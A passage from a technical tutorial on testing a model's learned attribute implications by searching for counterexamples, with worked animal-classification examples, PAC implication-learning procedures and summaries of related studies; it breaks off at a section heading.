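1. Write the implication as a target. For animal + flies + lays eggs → bird, the target is an input to which the model assigns animal, flies and lays eggs, but not bird.
2. Generate candidates that seem likely to hit the target.
3. Ask the model under study about every attribute in the table, including those that don't occur in the implication.
4. If the answers break the implication, check that the candidate is a legitimate input.
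5. Ask again, several times and in several wordings, and decide from the new answers alone.
6. Record the candidate and all its answers, whether or not it broke the rule, and return to step 2.

Suppose a run on the invented model finds five candidates whose first answers break the rule. The table shows how many of the 30 answers in step 5 were "yes", with ten answers to each of three wordings.

| Candidate | animal | flies | lays eggs | bird | Result |
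|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| butterfly | 30 | 30 | 29 | 0 | counterexample |
| ladybird | 28 | 30 | 30 | 27 | obeys the rule, since the model usually calls it a bird |
| mosquito | 3 | 30 | 30 | 0 | premise fails, since the model usually denies it is an animal |
| flying fox | 30 | 30 | 2 | 0 | premise fails, since the model usually denies it lays eggs |
| "a flying, egg-laying animal that isn't a bird" | – | – | – | – | rejected in step 4, because the input contains the answers |

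Only the butterfly refutes the rule. But according to the model, the mosquito lays eggs and isn't an animal, which refutes "lays eggs → animal", a rule this search wasn't testing. The reason to ask about every attribute is to find counterexamples like this one.

Step 5 ignores the first answers because the search used them to select the candidates. Suppose the search tries 5,000 kinds of bird that obey the rule, and the model wrongly denies "bird" in 2 per cent of single answers. About 100 kinds will look like counterexamples. If the errors are independent, requiring a majority of five new answers to deny "bird" leaves 0.008 false counterexamples on average. Counting the original answer as one of the five would leave 0.23.

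### Exceptions in the world and exceptions in the model

Butterflies, ladybirds and mosquitoes all fly and lay eggs but aren't birds, so all three are real-world exceptions to the rule. The model's answers break the rule only for the butterfly.

Conversely, a wrong answer from the model can produce a genuine counterexample. Flying foxes are bats and bear live young, but if the model had said "yes" to "lays eggs" 29 times out of 30, the flying fox would have been a genuine counterexample. The people running the search should not correct the model's answers or discard a candidate because the model is wrong about it.

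When a rule has real-world exceptions, they are good candidate counterexamples, since models learn much of what is true. A rule such as bird → animal has no such exceptions, so only the model's mistakes and odd cases like the toy kite can break it, and no reference work lists those.

### Retrieval from databases and the web

In *Attribute Exploration on the Web* (2013), Jäschke and Rudolph proposed turning each implication into a search query for counterexamples, which are objects that have every attribute of the premise but lack at least one attribute of the conclusion. If the search engine handles "or" badly, each attribute of the conclusion gets its own query. For animal + flies + lays eggs → bird, feathers, one query would exclude "bird" and the other "feathers".

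Jäschke and Rudolph's prototype sent such queries to Bing and showed the first ten results to a person, who decided whether they contained a counterexample. One question was whether all European countries belong to both NATO and the Schengen Area, which has no routine border checks between its members. At first, none of the results was a page about an individual country. When they added the words "politics", "history" and "geography" to the query that excluded "Schengen", eight of the top ten results were countries. Ukraine was a valid counterexample. Spain and Greece were false hits, since both belonged to the area but their pages lacked the word "Schengen". The search missed Romania, which was then outside the area, because its page mentioned that the country wanted to join. For the same reason, a query that excludes "bird" would miss a page on butterflies that lists birds among their predators.

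Querying DBPedia, a database of facts extracted from Wikipedia, worked better. A query for European countries outside NATO or the EU returned valid examples such as Albania and Andorra. But DBPedia had no category for the Schengen Area, so it couldn't answer the original question.

False hits matter less when the claim is about a model, because each candidate is checked against the model's own answers and a bad one only wastes a few questions. The bigger drawback is that the query searches for exceptions in the world, so for bird → animal it would return nothing. A better method is to query for the premise alone, which returns a long list of birds, and then ask the model whether each one is an animal. Retrieval then covers rare but real kinds well, but it still misses the toy kite, which no list of birds includes.

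### Small edits of known inputs

Candidates can also come from changing one thing about an input already in the table. The best starting points are inputs that are close to being counterexamples. The trout is an animal that lays eggs and isn't a bird, so it lacks only "flies". Looking for a flying version of it leads to the flying fish, which may well be a counterexample. An eagle satisfies the whole premise, so the edit should remove "bird" and keep the rest, as "mechanical eagle" or "eagle in a cartoon" might.

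Edits are good at finding the edges of a category, including edges unrelated to biology. For example, adding one word turns "kite", a bird, into "toy kite". Each edit changes only one thing, so it also suggests why the model's answer changed. Edits miss anything far from the recorded inputs, so no small edit of an eagle, a trout or a bat produces a butterfly. They also produce many strange inputs, which makes the check in step 4 more important.

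### Search guided by the model's scores

When the model's probabilities are available, software can measure how close each candidate comes to breaking the rule. With one cut-off t for all attributes, a suitable measure is

g = min(lowest premise score − t, t − lowest conclusion score)

If g is above zero, the input is a counterexample at that cut-off. With t at 0.5 and invented scores:

| Input | Lowest premise score | Score for "bird" | g |
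|---|---|---|---|
| eagle | 0.90 (lays eggs) | 0.98 | −0.48 |
| trout | 0.03 (flies) | 0.02 | −0.47 |
| bat | 0.20 (lays eggs) | 0.30 | −0.30 |
| flying fish | 0.44 (flies) | 0.04 | −0.06 |
| dragonfly | 0.72 (animal) | 0.03 | 0.22 |

The software keeps the candidates with the highest g, makes variants of them, scores the variants and repeats. Here it would keep the flying fish after the first round, although the flying fish isn't a counterexample, and would explore its variants more than the eagle's.

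This method doesn't require a hypothesis about why the model might fail, so it can find violations that nobody would have guessed. It fails when nearly all scores are close to 0 or 1, because most candidates then have almost the same g and the search has no direction. It can also get stuck on a group of near misses. Without further constraints, it tends to produce borderline cases or strings that no one would type. The value of g helps identify the borderline cases. The dragonfly's g of 0.22 means that the cut-off could move by up to 0.2 in either direction and the dragonfly would still break the rule, whereas a counterexample with a g of 0.01 would depend on the arbitrary choice of cut-off.

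### A language model asked for exceptions

Asking a current language model is probably the quickest way to find exceptions in the world. For example, it will name butterflies, bees and flying fish if asked for flying egg-layers that aren't birds. It is worse at finding the peculiarities of the model under study, unless the prompt includes some of that model's recorded answers and asks where that model might go wrong. Using the model under study to find its own counterexamples works even less well, since a model that classifies ladybirds as birds is unlikely to list them as an exception.

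Models also run out of obvious exceptions. *The Counterexample Game* (Drucker and Mahowald, 2026) tested this on 20 concepts, ten nouns and ten verbs, such as "friend", "game" and "to lie". Each began with a simple definition written by a philosopher. One copy of a model proposed a counterexample, another repaired the definition, and the process repeated, for 7,200 cycles in total. When Claude Opus 4.5 played both parts, 69 per cent of its first counterexamples were valid, but only 17 to 30 per cent of its sixth to tenth were. In longer chains that mixed three other models, the valid share fell from 48 to 9 per cent over 50 rounds. Showing the models the earlier rounds didn't help. Opus judged validity, and these percentages are probably too high.

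Other evidence comes from computer programs that contain a known error, where the task is to find an input that makes the program fail. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel and colleagues, 2025) tested models of early 2025 on 324 such programs, and the models broke fewer than 9 per cent. *CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested several later models on a different collection, using a system that could run the program, try small probes and correct its own failed attempts. The system broke 64.8 per cent of the programs with DeepSeek V3.2 and 51.4 per cent with GPT-5-Mini. Because the collections differ, the gap between 9 and 65 per cent doesn't measure progress. Reasoning clearly mattered, though, since DeepSeek V3.2 broke only 23.8 per cent with its reasoning mode switched off.

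Shi and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time, using GPT-5-Mini. Without the loop that corrects failed attempts, the success rate fell from 51.4 to 46.6 per cent. Removing the random and extreme-size tests, or the module that analyses the program, lowered it by less than two points in each case, so the parts mostly found the same errors. The exception was a specialised attack on programs that use a certain kind of hashing, which applied to about 0.4 per cent of the programs and broke all of them. This supports adding a generator that works differently from the others when testing an implication hierarchy, even if it rarely finds anything.

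### Checking that a candidate is legitimate

An input can appear to break a rule without providing any evidence about the rule. An ambiguous word such as "crane" can do this, and a sentence that states its own answers tests only the model's reading comprehension. Before the search, the tester should therefore write down what counts as an input, for example "a common noun or noun phrase with one meaning, which mentions none of the attributes".

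Checking only the apparent counterexamples saves work, but the checker may be tempted to protect the rule by calling an awkward input illegitimate. Hiding the model's answers from the checker and mixing in candidates that obeyed the rule helps prevent this. Near-copies of the elicitation inputs distort a violation rate, but they are allowed here because a single violation, even on "a golden eagle", shows that the rule is false.

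The problem is common. When Sinha and colleagues tried random search, 35 per cent of the samples ended in a false counterexample. Shi and colleagues use a program to decide whether an input is legal. Before relying on it, they try to get illegal inputs past it and check whether it wrongly rejects legal but unusual ones, such as the smallest size allowed. Either kind of error leads to a correction, and fewer than 5 per cent of cases needed a human expert. Programming experts then checked a random sample of 600 of the resulting test cases and found all of them valid, which puts the rate of invalid cases below 0.5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. A rule for nouns could be tested in the same two ways, by checking that it rejects "crane" and accepts "aye-aye".

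Many testers will want a language model to check the counterexamples, and Drucker and Mahowald have the most useful data on this. They and three philosophy graduate students judged 60 of Opus's counterexamples. Each judge chose one of four verdicts: the definition wrongly includes the case, the definition wrongly excludes it, the definition already handles it correctly, or the case is unclear. Either of the first two meant accepting the counterexample as valid. The humans accepted 32 per cent on average, and Opus accepted 60 per cent.

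One disputed case was children's make-believe without fixed rules, offered as a counterexample to a definition of "game". Opus accepted it and appealed to developmental psychologists, while four of the five humans said such play isn't a game. The humans also disagreed with each other, with Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement) ranging from 0.10 to 0.38 between pairs. Kappa was 0.42 between Opus and the human majority, so the model agreed fairly well with the humans about which counterexamples were better, but it accepted much weaker ones.

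By their counts, human judges accepted the counterexample in 84 of 180 judgements (47 per cent) when Opus also accepted it, and in 12 of 120 (10 per cent) when Opus rejected it. A judge like this is useful for discarding bad candidates, but a person should check the ones it accepts.

Testing a model's implications avoids half of this difficulty. People can disagree about whether make-believe is a game, but the output of the model under study shows whether it classifies make-believe as one. The judge has to decide only whether the input is legitimate, and should never decide whether a butterfly is "really" a bird.

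### Feeding counterexamples into repairs

Letting the software repair each broken rule can make the rules much longer without making them much more accurate. In the 50-round chains of Drucker and Mahowald, definitions grew from 11 to 95 words on average, but their accuracy, as rated by Opus, rose only a little in the first two rounds and then levelled off. The definitions turned into something like lists, even though the prompt told the models not to merely list exceptions. Drucker and Mahowald suggest that many repairs may have responded to problems that didn't exist, since most of the counterexamples were invalid.

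Genuine counterexamples can help a great deal. Liu, Sala and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents*, had language models work out a hidden regular expression, a formula that describes a set of strings. After each guess, a program compared the guess with the hidden expression and returned strings on which the two differed. The comparison is exact, so every counterexample was real. These are the success rates of gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on the hardest tasks in each of two versions of the notation:

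| Feedback | Simple notation | Extended notation |
|---|---|---|
| random labelled strings | 3.2% | 38.9% |
| counterexamples | 23.8% | 68.5% |
| counterexamples, with extra steps for reflection and repair | 38.1% | 74.1% |

With the highest reasoning setting and the extra steps, GPT-5.4 reached 85.7 per cent on the hardest tasks in the simple notation. Definitions of "friend" and regular expressions are too different to compare directly, but the reliability of the counterexamples is probably one reason why one loop improved its answers and the other mostly lengthened them. A neural network can't be compared exactly with a list of implications, so steps 4 and 5 have to make up for that, and they should come before any repair.

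Grouping the counterexamples helped too. Liu, Sala and colleagues combined strings that fail for the same reason into one pattern, such as "S" followed by any digit and "#run", which stands for ten strings. On one set of medium-difficulty tasks, this raised the success rate from 47.6 to 85.7 per cent. In the animal example, butterfly, moth and dragonfly would become "flying insects". Their program can guarantee that every string in a group is a counterexample, but with a neural network someone has to test several members, because some may obey the rule, as the ladybird does.

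### What a search result supports

A confirmed counterexample, however it was found, refutes an exact implication, but not the claim that the implication holds 99 per cent of the time.

The number of counterexamples a search finds doesn't measure how often the rule fails. Suppose a search tries 200 candidates and confirms 60 counterexamples, all of them butterflies and moths. Because the search targeted insects, its 30 per cent hit rate doesn't estimate the overall violation rate, which a random sample might put at 0.5 per cent. The 60 counterexamples may also amount to a single finding, that the model classifies insects as flying egg-layers.

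A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret. Jäschke and Rudolph provisionally treat an implication as valid when the search turns up no counterexample, although they stress that web results are usually both incomplete and partly wrong. How much a failed search should count depends on its *power*, the chance that it would have found a counterexample to a false rule. If the power is s and the checks remove all false counterexamples, a failed search multiplies the odds that the rule is false by 1 − s. Take a rule that has a 20 per cent chance of being false before the search:

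| Power of the search | Chance that the rule is false after the search fails |
|---|---|
| 9% | 18.5% |
| 65% | 8.0% |
| 95% | 1.2% |

If a search has a power of 9 per cent, roughly what Sinha and colleagues measured on faulty programs, failing to find a counterexample barely changes how likely the rule is to be true. Their figure can't be assumed for an animal hierarchy, because the power has to be measured on the same kind of rule, with the same model and the same budget of questions.

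### Planting false implications

The way to measure the search's power is to mix rules known to be false of the model into the list and count how many the search refutes. The person or system doing the search mustn't know which rules are the false ones or have access to the counterexamples already on record.

The easiest false rules to obtain are those the oracle rejected during exploration, such as animal → lays eggs, with the known counterexample (the bat) hidden from the search. Dropping an attribute from the premise of a good rule can produce new ones. In *Learning to Disprove*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) applied this method to about 322,000 mathematical theorems, removing one hypothesis at a time. This produced about 575,000 candidate false statements, which they used to train models to look for counterexamples.

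They warn that dropping a hypothesis doesn't always make a theorem false, since the theorem may hold without it. The same is true of implications. The trout is a counterexample if "flies" is dropped from the rule animal + flies + lays eggs → bird, feathers, and the bat is one if "lays eggs" is dropped. But dropping "animal" changes nothing, because it is one of the redundant attributes typical of a canonical basis. Each planted rule therefore needs at least one confirmed counterexample before it goes into the list.

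Li and colleagues also point out that if the original theorem is true, any counterexample to the shortened statement must not satisfy the dropped hypothesis. Dropping "flies" gives the rule animal + lays eggs → bird, feathers. The trout is an exception to this rule and doesn't fly, as expected. If a search returns a butterfly, which does fly, the butterfly refutes the original rule as well.

Rules made this way tend to be too easy to refute, because trout and other fish are common, whereas exceptions to a rule that survived exploration are probably rare. To plant rare exceptions, the tester can put a small program between the search and the model that changes selected answers, for instance from "yes" to "no" whenever the question is whether an owl is an animal. The tester then knows exactly how frequent the exceptions to the rule bird → animal are. This isn't a fair test of a score-guided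 search, because the model's scores for owls and similar birds don't reflect the changed answers.

Power should be reported separately for common and rare exceptions. With 30 planted rules in each group, the results might look like this:

| Violation rate of the planted rules | Refuted | 95% lower limit for the power |
|---|---|---|
| 20 to 50% | 30 of 30 | 90% |
| 2 to 20% | 24 of 30 | 64% |
| below 2% | 9 of 30 | 17% |

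This search refuted 63 of the 90 planted rules, or 70 per cent, but that overall rate overstates how well it finds rare exceptions. When it finds no counterexample to a rule, we can be fairly confident that the rule doesn't fail for a fifth of its premise cases, but it may well fail for one in a hundred.

Repeating the same search finds fewer new counterexamples than independent attempts would. The model that Li and colleagues trained solved 222 of 1,058 counterexample problems at the first attempt, or 21 per cent. If every attempt at every problem had an independent 21 per cent chance, nine attempts would solve 88 per cent, but they solved only 302, or 29 per cent. Some of the problems are faulty and may have no solution, but most of the gap probably arises because the model tends to fail repeatedly on the same problems. Repeated failures on a rule should therefore count as one failed search,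 with the power measured over all the attempts allowed. Using the remaining questions on a different generator is usually a better way to raise the power, and the planted rules will show whether it refutes any that the others missed.

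## Guarantees from sampled queries

Violation counts and searches for counterexamples can show that a rule on the list is false, but not that a rule is missing. If someone deleted the rule (bird → animal, feathers, lays eggs) from the list for the animal table, the other three rules would still pass every test, although the list would now allow birds that aren't animals. Computational learning theory, which studies how many examples or questions it takes to learn something, has procedures that learn a list of implications from questions, with a guarantee that covers both false rules and missing ones.

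### Three kinds of question

A *membership query* is a question about whether the true list allows a given set of attributes. For the six-row animal table, the answer is yes for {animal, lays eggs} but no for {bird}, because every bird in the table is also an animal.

In an *equivalence query*, the learner presents a whole list of rules and asks whether it allows exactly the right sets. If it doesn't, the oracle must return a counterexample. A *positive counterexample* is a set that the list wrongly forbids, like the butterfly's row, and it shows that a rule in the list is false. A *negative counterexample* is a set that the list wrongly allows, as {bird} would be after the deletion above, and it shows that a rule is missing.

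Attribute exploration uses *implication queries*, which are questions about whether every input with the attributes in A also has those in B.

### Learning from counterexamples

In 1992 Angluin, Frazier and Pitt published an algorithm that learns implications from membership and equivalence queries. Borchmann, Hanika and Obiedkov (2017), in *On the Usability of Probably Approximately Correct Implication Bases*, restate it in the terms of formal concept analysis. It starts with an empty list, which allows every set, and presents its current list in an equivalence query. What it does next depends on the answer:

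- After a positive counterexample, it takes every rule that the counterexample breaks and removes from the conclusion the attributes that the counterexample lacks.
- After a negative counterexample, it looks for a premise it can shorten. It keeps only the attributes that the premise shares with the counterexample, and accepts the shorter premise if a membership query shows that the truth forbids that set. If no premise can be shortened, the counterexample becomes the premise of a new rule, with all attributes as the conclusion.

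Here is a run on three of the attributes, bird, animal and lays eggs:

| Counterexample | Kind | List afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| {bird, lays eggs} | negative | bird + lays eggs → animal |
| {bird} | negative | bird → animal, lays eggs |
| {lays eggs} | negative | bird → animal, lays eggs; lays eggs → animal, bird |
| {animal, lays eggs} (the trout) | positive | bird → animal, lays eggs; lays eggs → animal |

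In the second step, the premise "bird + lays eggs" shrinks to "bird". In the third, "bird" and {lays eggs} share no attributes, and the true rules allow the empty set because of the teapot, so the algorithm adds a new rule. It then uses the trout to remove "bird" from that rule's conclusion. The fifth equivalence query returns "yes". The run also uses two membership queries.

The result is the canonical basis, whichever counterexamples the oracle chooses. If there are n attributes and m rules, counting a rule once for each attribute in its conclusion, the number of equivalence queries grows at most in proportion to mn, and the number of membership queries at most in proportion to m²n.

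Attribute exploration has no such limit. Suppose the attributes include 20 pairs, and the only rules are that any input with both members of a pair also has the attribute "odd". The canonical basis has only 20 implications, but exploration can't finish until the oracle has supplied 2^20 (1,048,576) rows, one for each way of choosing one member from every pair.

### Why nobody can answer an equivalence query about a network

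A neural network contains no written list of rules to compare with a proposed list. Blum and colleagues therefore see no way to answer an equivalence query about a network except by checking every combination of attributes. Each added attribute doubles the number of combinations, so 25 attributes give 33,554,432 and 60 give more than 10^18.

A membership query was easy in that experiment because the combination of attributes was itself the input, so one run of the model answered it. If the model assigns the attributes, as in the animal example, even a membership query is hard. Running the model on "robin" gives the robin's row, but no number of runs can prove that no input has exactly the row {bird}.

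A human expert would also struggle. Borchmann, Hanika and Obiedkov (2018), in *Probably approximately correct learning of Horn envelopes from queries*, point out that a negative counterexample describes something that doesn't exist, and that people can't reasonably be expected to produce such descriptions easily. A deeper problem is that every correct list has to allow {animal}, because of the bat and the trout, although no input has that row. An oracle that answers from the rows would return {animal} as a negative counterexample to even the best possible list, so the algorithm would never receive a "yes".

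They use only implication queries, which an expert can answer. To check whether the truth allows a set A, the procedure asks about each attribute outside A whether A implies it. The truth allows A exactly when every answer is "no". For {animal}, the trout refutes "bird", "feathers" and "flies", and the bat refutes "lays eggs", so the procedure correctly counts the set as allowed. The procedure also asks whether A is impossible, meaning that no input has all its attributes. For this check, the oracle only needs to answer yes or no, without supplying counterexamples.

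### How many samples replace one equivalence query

For the equivalence query, Borchmann and colleagues use random sampling, an idea that goes back to Angluin. Let ε be the share of attribute sets on which the final list may be wrong, and δ the probability with which the procedure may miss that target. In place of the i-th equivalence query, the procedure draws

⌈(1/ε)(i + ln(1/δ))⌉

random attribute sets, including each attribute with probability one half. The brackets mean rounding up. If the current list and the truth disagree about one of the sets, that set serves as the counterexample. If they agree about all of them, the procedure stops and returns the list. Such a list is called *probably approximately correct*, or PAC.

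The proof is short. Suppose the current list is wrong about more than a share ε of all attribute sets. One random set then fails to reveal an error with probability below 1 − ε, and ℓ independent sets all fail with probability below (1 − ε)^ℓ, which is at most e^(−εℓ). If ℓ is at least (i + ln(1/δ))/ε, this is at most δe^(−i). The procedure returns a bad list only if such a failure happens at the first query, or the second, or a later one. The total probability is therefore at most

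δ(e^(−1) + e^(−2) + e^(−3) + …) = δ/(e − 1) ≈ 0.58δ

which is less than δ. The procedure also has to stop eventually, because the 1992 algorithm needs only a limited number of counterexamples, whatever they are.

With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, the first equivalence query takes 100 × (1 + 2.303) samples, which rounds up to 331. The tenth takes 1,231 and the hundredth 10,231. The number has to grow because every query is another chance to stop too early.

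The 331 is close to the 299 clean cases needed to certify a single rule below 1 per cent because Borchmann and colleagues allow the i-th query a failure probability of δ/2^i, which is 0.05 for the first. 299 samples would be enough for that, but the formula is simplified and gives a slightly larger number. The version in the 2017 study uses a base-2 logarithm instead of the natural one and gives 433.

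But the 299 cases are inputs that satisfy a premise, while the 331 samples are arbitrary combinations of attributes. Checking each combination can take as many implication queries as there are attributes. The guarantee also assumes a correct answer to each query. For a trained model, each answer is a general claim about the model's behaviour, which is the kind of claim a held-out test is meant to check.

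### Two ways of being approximately right

The guarantee above uses a weak measure of error, the fraction of all attribute sets that one list allows and the other forbids. If only a few sets are actually possible, even the absurd rule "nothing is possible" has a low error. For example, 25 attributes give 33,554,432 sets. If 5,000 of these are possible, the rule is wrong only about those 5,000, or 0.015 per cent of all sets.

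The 2017 study gives a real example, a table of 13 Star Alliance airlines and the nine regions they flew to before 2002. With ε = 0.5, one run returned five rules, including that no airline flies to the Caribbean, that none flies to the Middle East, and that none flies to both Europe and the Asia-Pacific region. The weak error was about 0.11, well within the limit, but 11 of the 13 airlines break at least one rule. The exceptions are Ansett Australia and British Midlands, which each served a single region.

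The *strong* measure compares closures, counting the attribute sets from which the list and the truth derive different attributes. In the animal table, the absurd rule has a weak error of 7/32, because the truth allows seven of the 32 sets, but a strong error of 100 per cent. The eagle has all five attributes, so no set is impossible, and the absurd rule gives every set the wrong closure. A list with a small strong error always has a small weak error, but the converse isn't true.

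The strong version needs one more step, because a set with the wrong closure isn't always a counterexample that the algorithm can use. Suppose the current list contains only lays eggs → animal, and the random set is {bird, lays eggs}. This set violates both the list and the true implications, so it is neither a positive nor a negative counterexample. The procedure computes the set's closure under the list, {bird, lays eggs, animal}, and asks the oracle whether the original set really implies it. If it didn't, the oracle would return a positive counterexample. Here it does, so the procedure checks whether the closure satisfies the true implications. It doesn't, because birds also have feathers, so the closure becomes a negative counterexample. The extra step doesn't change the sample sizes.

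### The zoo experiment

Borchmann and colleagues tried the weak version on a standard table of 101 animals, with attributes such as "airborne", "milk" and "backbone". They converted the number of legs into six yes-or-no attributes, one for each value, and did the same with the animal's type. The canonical basis has 141 implications. A program acted as the expert by looking up the answers in the table.

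| ε | Implications learned | Queries to the expert |
|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 24 | 59,852 |
| 1/1000 | 38 | 1,016,796 |
| 1/10000 | 95 | 53,455,186 |

Ordinary attribute exploration would have found all 141 implications with at most 242 questions, since each question either confirms an implication or adds one of the 101 animals to the working table. No human expert could answer even 59,852 questions. The sampling procedure is faster only in the worst case, and the zoo dataset is far from that case.

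To judge the lists, Borchmann and colleagues defined two measures over all attribute sets. *Precision* is the share of sets from which the list derives only attributes that really follow. *Recall* is the share of sets from which the list derives every attribute that really follows. They estimated both from about 35,000 random sets, enough to make it very unlikely that they overestimated by 0.01 or more.

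Precision was always 1. Recall varied widely, even between runs with the same settings. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.9, three runs had recalls of 0.08, 0.90 and 0.81. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, three runs had recalls of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.00, although the average over 1,000 runs at these settings was about 0.80. Three values this low would be unlikely with that average.

The perfect precision is surprising, because many of the rules were false. One published list of 24 implications had a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.92, yet six of the implications fail in the table. These six include the rules that all six-legged animals are airborne, hairy and venomous, and that all birds (type 2) are as big as a cat.

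This happens because almost no random attribute set describes an animal. Every animal has one number of legs and one type, but a random set usually contains several of each. There are six leg attributes and seven type attributes, so the chance that a random set contains at most one of each is 7/64 × 8/128, or about 0.7 per cent. No animal fits the other 99.3 per cent of sets, so every conclusion about them holds because there are no counterexamples. Any list, however wrong, therefore has a precision of at least 0.993 on this table.

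Recall is affected as well. For 99.3 per cent of the sets, the correct conclusion is that the combination is impossible, so recall mostly measures whether a list detects impossible combinations. The rule "nothing is possible" detects them all, so its recall is exactly 1. Its precision is at least 0.993 and its strong error is below 0.01. Comparing closures excludes this rule when some input has all the attributes, as the eagle does, but not when many attributes exclude each other.

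A second dataset, with 699 breast cancer cases, shows the same effect. Most of its attributes are the ten possible values of nine measurements. Its canonical basis has 10,739 implications, yet lists of 38 to 50 implications reached recalls of 0.99 or 1.00 at ε = 0.01. Randomly filled tables of the same size and density also produced high recalls, averaging 0.90 for the zoo data's dimensions and 0.97 for the cancer data's. A high recall therefore isn't evidence that a list captures any structure in the data.

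Borchmann and colleagues describe a variant that avoids false rules if the oracle answers correctly. It queries the oracle about each attribute before adding it to a rule's conclusion, so its list contains only rules that the oracle has confirmed. Sampling is then needed only to find missing rules.

### Counting rules instead of attribute sets

The 2017 study defines precision and recall differently. Precision is the share of the learned rules that are valid, and recall is the share of the canonical basis that follows from the learned rules. By this definition, the published zoo list has a precision of 18/24, or 0.75, and "nothing is possible" has a precision of 0. These measures are more relevant to testing a hierarchy, although they weight all rules equally, whether a rule hardly ever applies or applies to half of all inputs.

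Borchmann and colleagues tested the procedure on 2,835 tables from BibSonomy, a website for sharing bookmarks and references. Each table had 12 attributes, and the canonical bases had between 1 and 189 implications. The average weak error was always below ε, often far below it. Precision and recall were close to 1 for small ε and fell steeply as ε grew, while δ made little difference. On 3,939 random tables with 10 attributes, precision and recall both averaged 0.999 at ε = 0.01.

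Larger tables are likely to give worse results than these, because ten attributes allow only 1,024 sets and the procedure comes close to checking all of them. Learning ten rules takes at least eleven equivalence queries, and at ε = 0.01 the eleventh alone requires at least 1,100 random sets. With 25 attributes, the same 1,100 samples would cover at most 0.003 per cent of the sets.

With ε and δ both at 0.1, one run on the Star Alliance table recovered 12 of the 13 implications in the canonical basis. In place of the last, it returned the rule that no airline serves a certain combination of seven regions. Lufthansa, which served all seven, is the only counterexample. Borchmann and colleagues write that this rule still has very high confidence. By the definition used here, however, its confidence is 0, because Lufthansa is the only airline that satisfies the premise. The rule's violation share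 is low, at 1 in 13 airlines.

### Drawing more realistic attribute sets

The 2017 study shows that the proof works for attribute sets drawn from any distribution, not just a uniform one. The guarantee then limits the probability of an error under that distribution, which can leave out impossible combinations such as a four-legged animal with six legs.

Rows from held-out inputs, the obvious samples to use, can reveal false rules but not missing ones, because every real input obeys all the true rules. If 331 random rows obey the whole list, probably fewer than 1 per cent of inputs break any rule on it. This figure covers the list as a whole and does not measure its completeness, since an empty list would pass the same test.

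Partial rows would work better. The tester takes a held-out row, deletes each attribute with probability one half, and compares the closures of what remains. The penguin's row might leave {feathers, lays eggs}, from which the list should derive "bird" and "animal" but not "flies". Every such set fits at least one real input, so no conclusion holds merely because no input could contradict it, and the absurd rule fails every time. The same proof applies, but ε is now the share of these partial descriptions that the list completes wrongly.

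Someone still has to supply the correct closures. The attributes shared by all inputs in the held-out table that fit the partial description are an estimate of the closure. This estimate may contain too many attributes when only a few inputs fit, as in the animal table before the butterfly was added.

These guarantees do not extend to attributes outside the table. Yang and Lee note that the classical result for exploration assumes a set of attributes fixed from the start, and the sampling guarantee makes the same assumption.

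### What the Horn envelope leaves out

Even a perfect list of implications may describe a model poorly. The Horn envelope, the strongest list of implications true of the model, has to allow the overlap of any two allowed combinations, even when the model itself rules that overlap out. Either–or behaviour leads to many of these extra combinations.

Suppose the model answers five questions about each input, and each question has two possible labels, such as "living" and "artefact". Every input gets exactly one label per question, so 2^5 = 32 combinations can occur. A living thing and an artefact share neither label, so the envelope must also allow inputs with neither. It therefore allows 3^5 = 243 combinations, of which 211 never occur. With 20 such questions, only 0.03 per cent of the allowed combinations could occur. The rules state only that no input has both labels for a question, so no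 held-out input would violate them.

Blum and colleagues quote an older criterion from Dechter and Pearl that a list of implications is a reasonable approximation only if the combinations it allows add just a fraction to those that really occur. A tester can roughly check this by counting how many of the allowed combinations appear in a large held-out table.

Either–or behaviour can also trap the 1992 algorithm in a loop, as Blum and colleagues show with an abstract example. To put the example in terms of labels, suppose every input is living or an artefact, and the oracle returns {flies}, which never occurs alone. The algorithm adds the rule that whatever flies has every other attribute. A bat then reduces the conclusion to "living", and an aeroplane removes that too. The list of rules is now what it was at the start, so the oracle can return {flies} again. Their own algorithm detects from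 the bat and the aeroplane that no implication can exclude {flies}, and stores the exception separately as "whatever flies has at least one other attribute". It always stops, but it may need exponentially many queries if there are many such exceptions.

A simple remedy is to add a column for the absence of each attribute. "Whatever flies is an animal or a machine" then becomes flies + not animal → machine, which is an ordinary implication. Blum and colleagues use the same technique to prove that learning Horn envelopes efficiently is at least as hard as learning arbitrary yes-or-no rules, a problem believed to have no efficient solution. The extra columns double the number of attributes and make the list of implications longer and harder to read.

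### The experiment on BERT and RoBERTa

In an early application of query learning to language models, Blum and colleagues ran an experiment on gender and occupation with four models from 2018 and 2019. They encoded each input as 26 yes-or-no values, one for each of five periods of birth, nine places, ten occupations and two genders, with at most one "yes" in each group. If a group had no "yes", the corresponding sentence contained a phrase such as "an unknown place".

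They simulated each equivalence query with a random batch and capped the number of queries at 50, 100 or 200. They ran every model ten times at each cap and treated a rule as reliable if it appeared in at least seven runs. At a cap of 100, each model had between seven and nine reliable rules, and all but one linked only an occupation and a gender. The exception was a rule from RoBERTa-large that male singers were born before 1875.

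At a cap of 200, fewer than seven runs found that rule, and more complicated rules appeared. For BERT-large, all ten runs found that female lawyers are in Australia, meaning that among sentences about lawyers, the model chose "She" only when the place was Australia. The average time per run for BERT-base rose from 72 minutes at the lowest cap to 194 and then 723 as the cap increased, so many runs were probably still finding counterexamples when they reached the lower caps. The sampling guarantee doesn't cover a run that ends at a cap, because it requires a final batch without a counterexample.

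Finding a rule in all ten runs doesn't establish its violation rate either. The runs use the same model and sentence pattern, so they differ only in the combinations they draw. Suppose a rule has a single exception among the 1,980 combinations the encoding allows, counting an unstated gender as a third option. A run that checks 500 random combinations would miss the exception 78 per cent of the time, and the rule would then survive in at least seven of ten runs about 84 per cent of the time.

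The encoding produces only 6 × 10 × 11 = 660 different sentences, so it would have been easy to run the model on all of them and answer the equivalence queries exactly. Running it on just the 60 sentences about nurses gives the exact violation rate of "no nurse is male" for this sentence pattern. Sampling becomes necessary only with more attributes or freer text.

A similar mismatch occurred when other researchers extracted automata, simple machines that move between a fixed number of states, from recurrent neural networks. Ozaki reports in *Actively Learning from Machine Learning Models with Queries and Counterexamples (Extended Abstract)* that the learning algorithm assumed an automaton could reproduce the networks' behaviour, and that the networks' answers didn't always meet this assumption.

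### Newer language models as teachers

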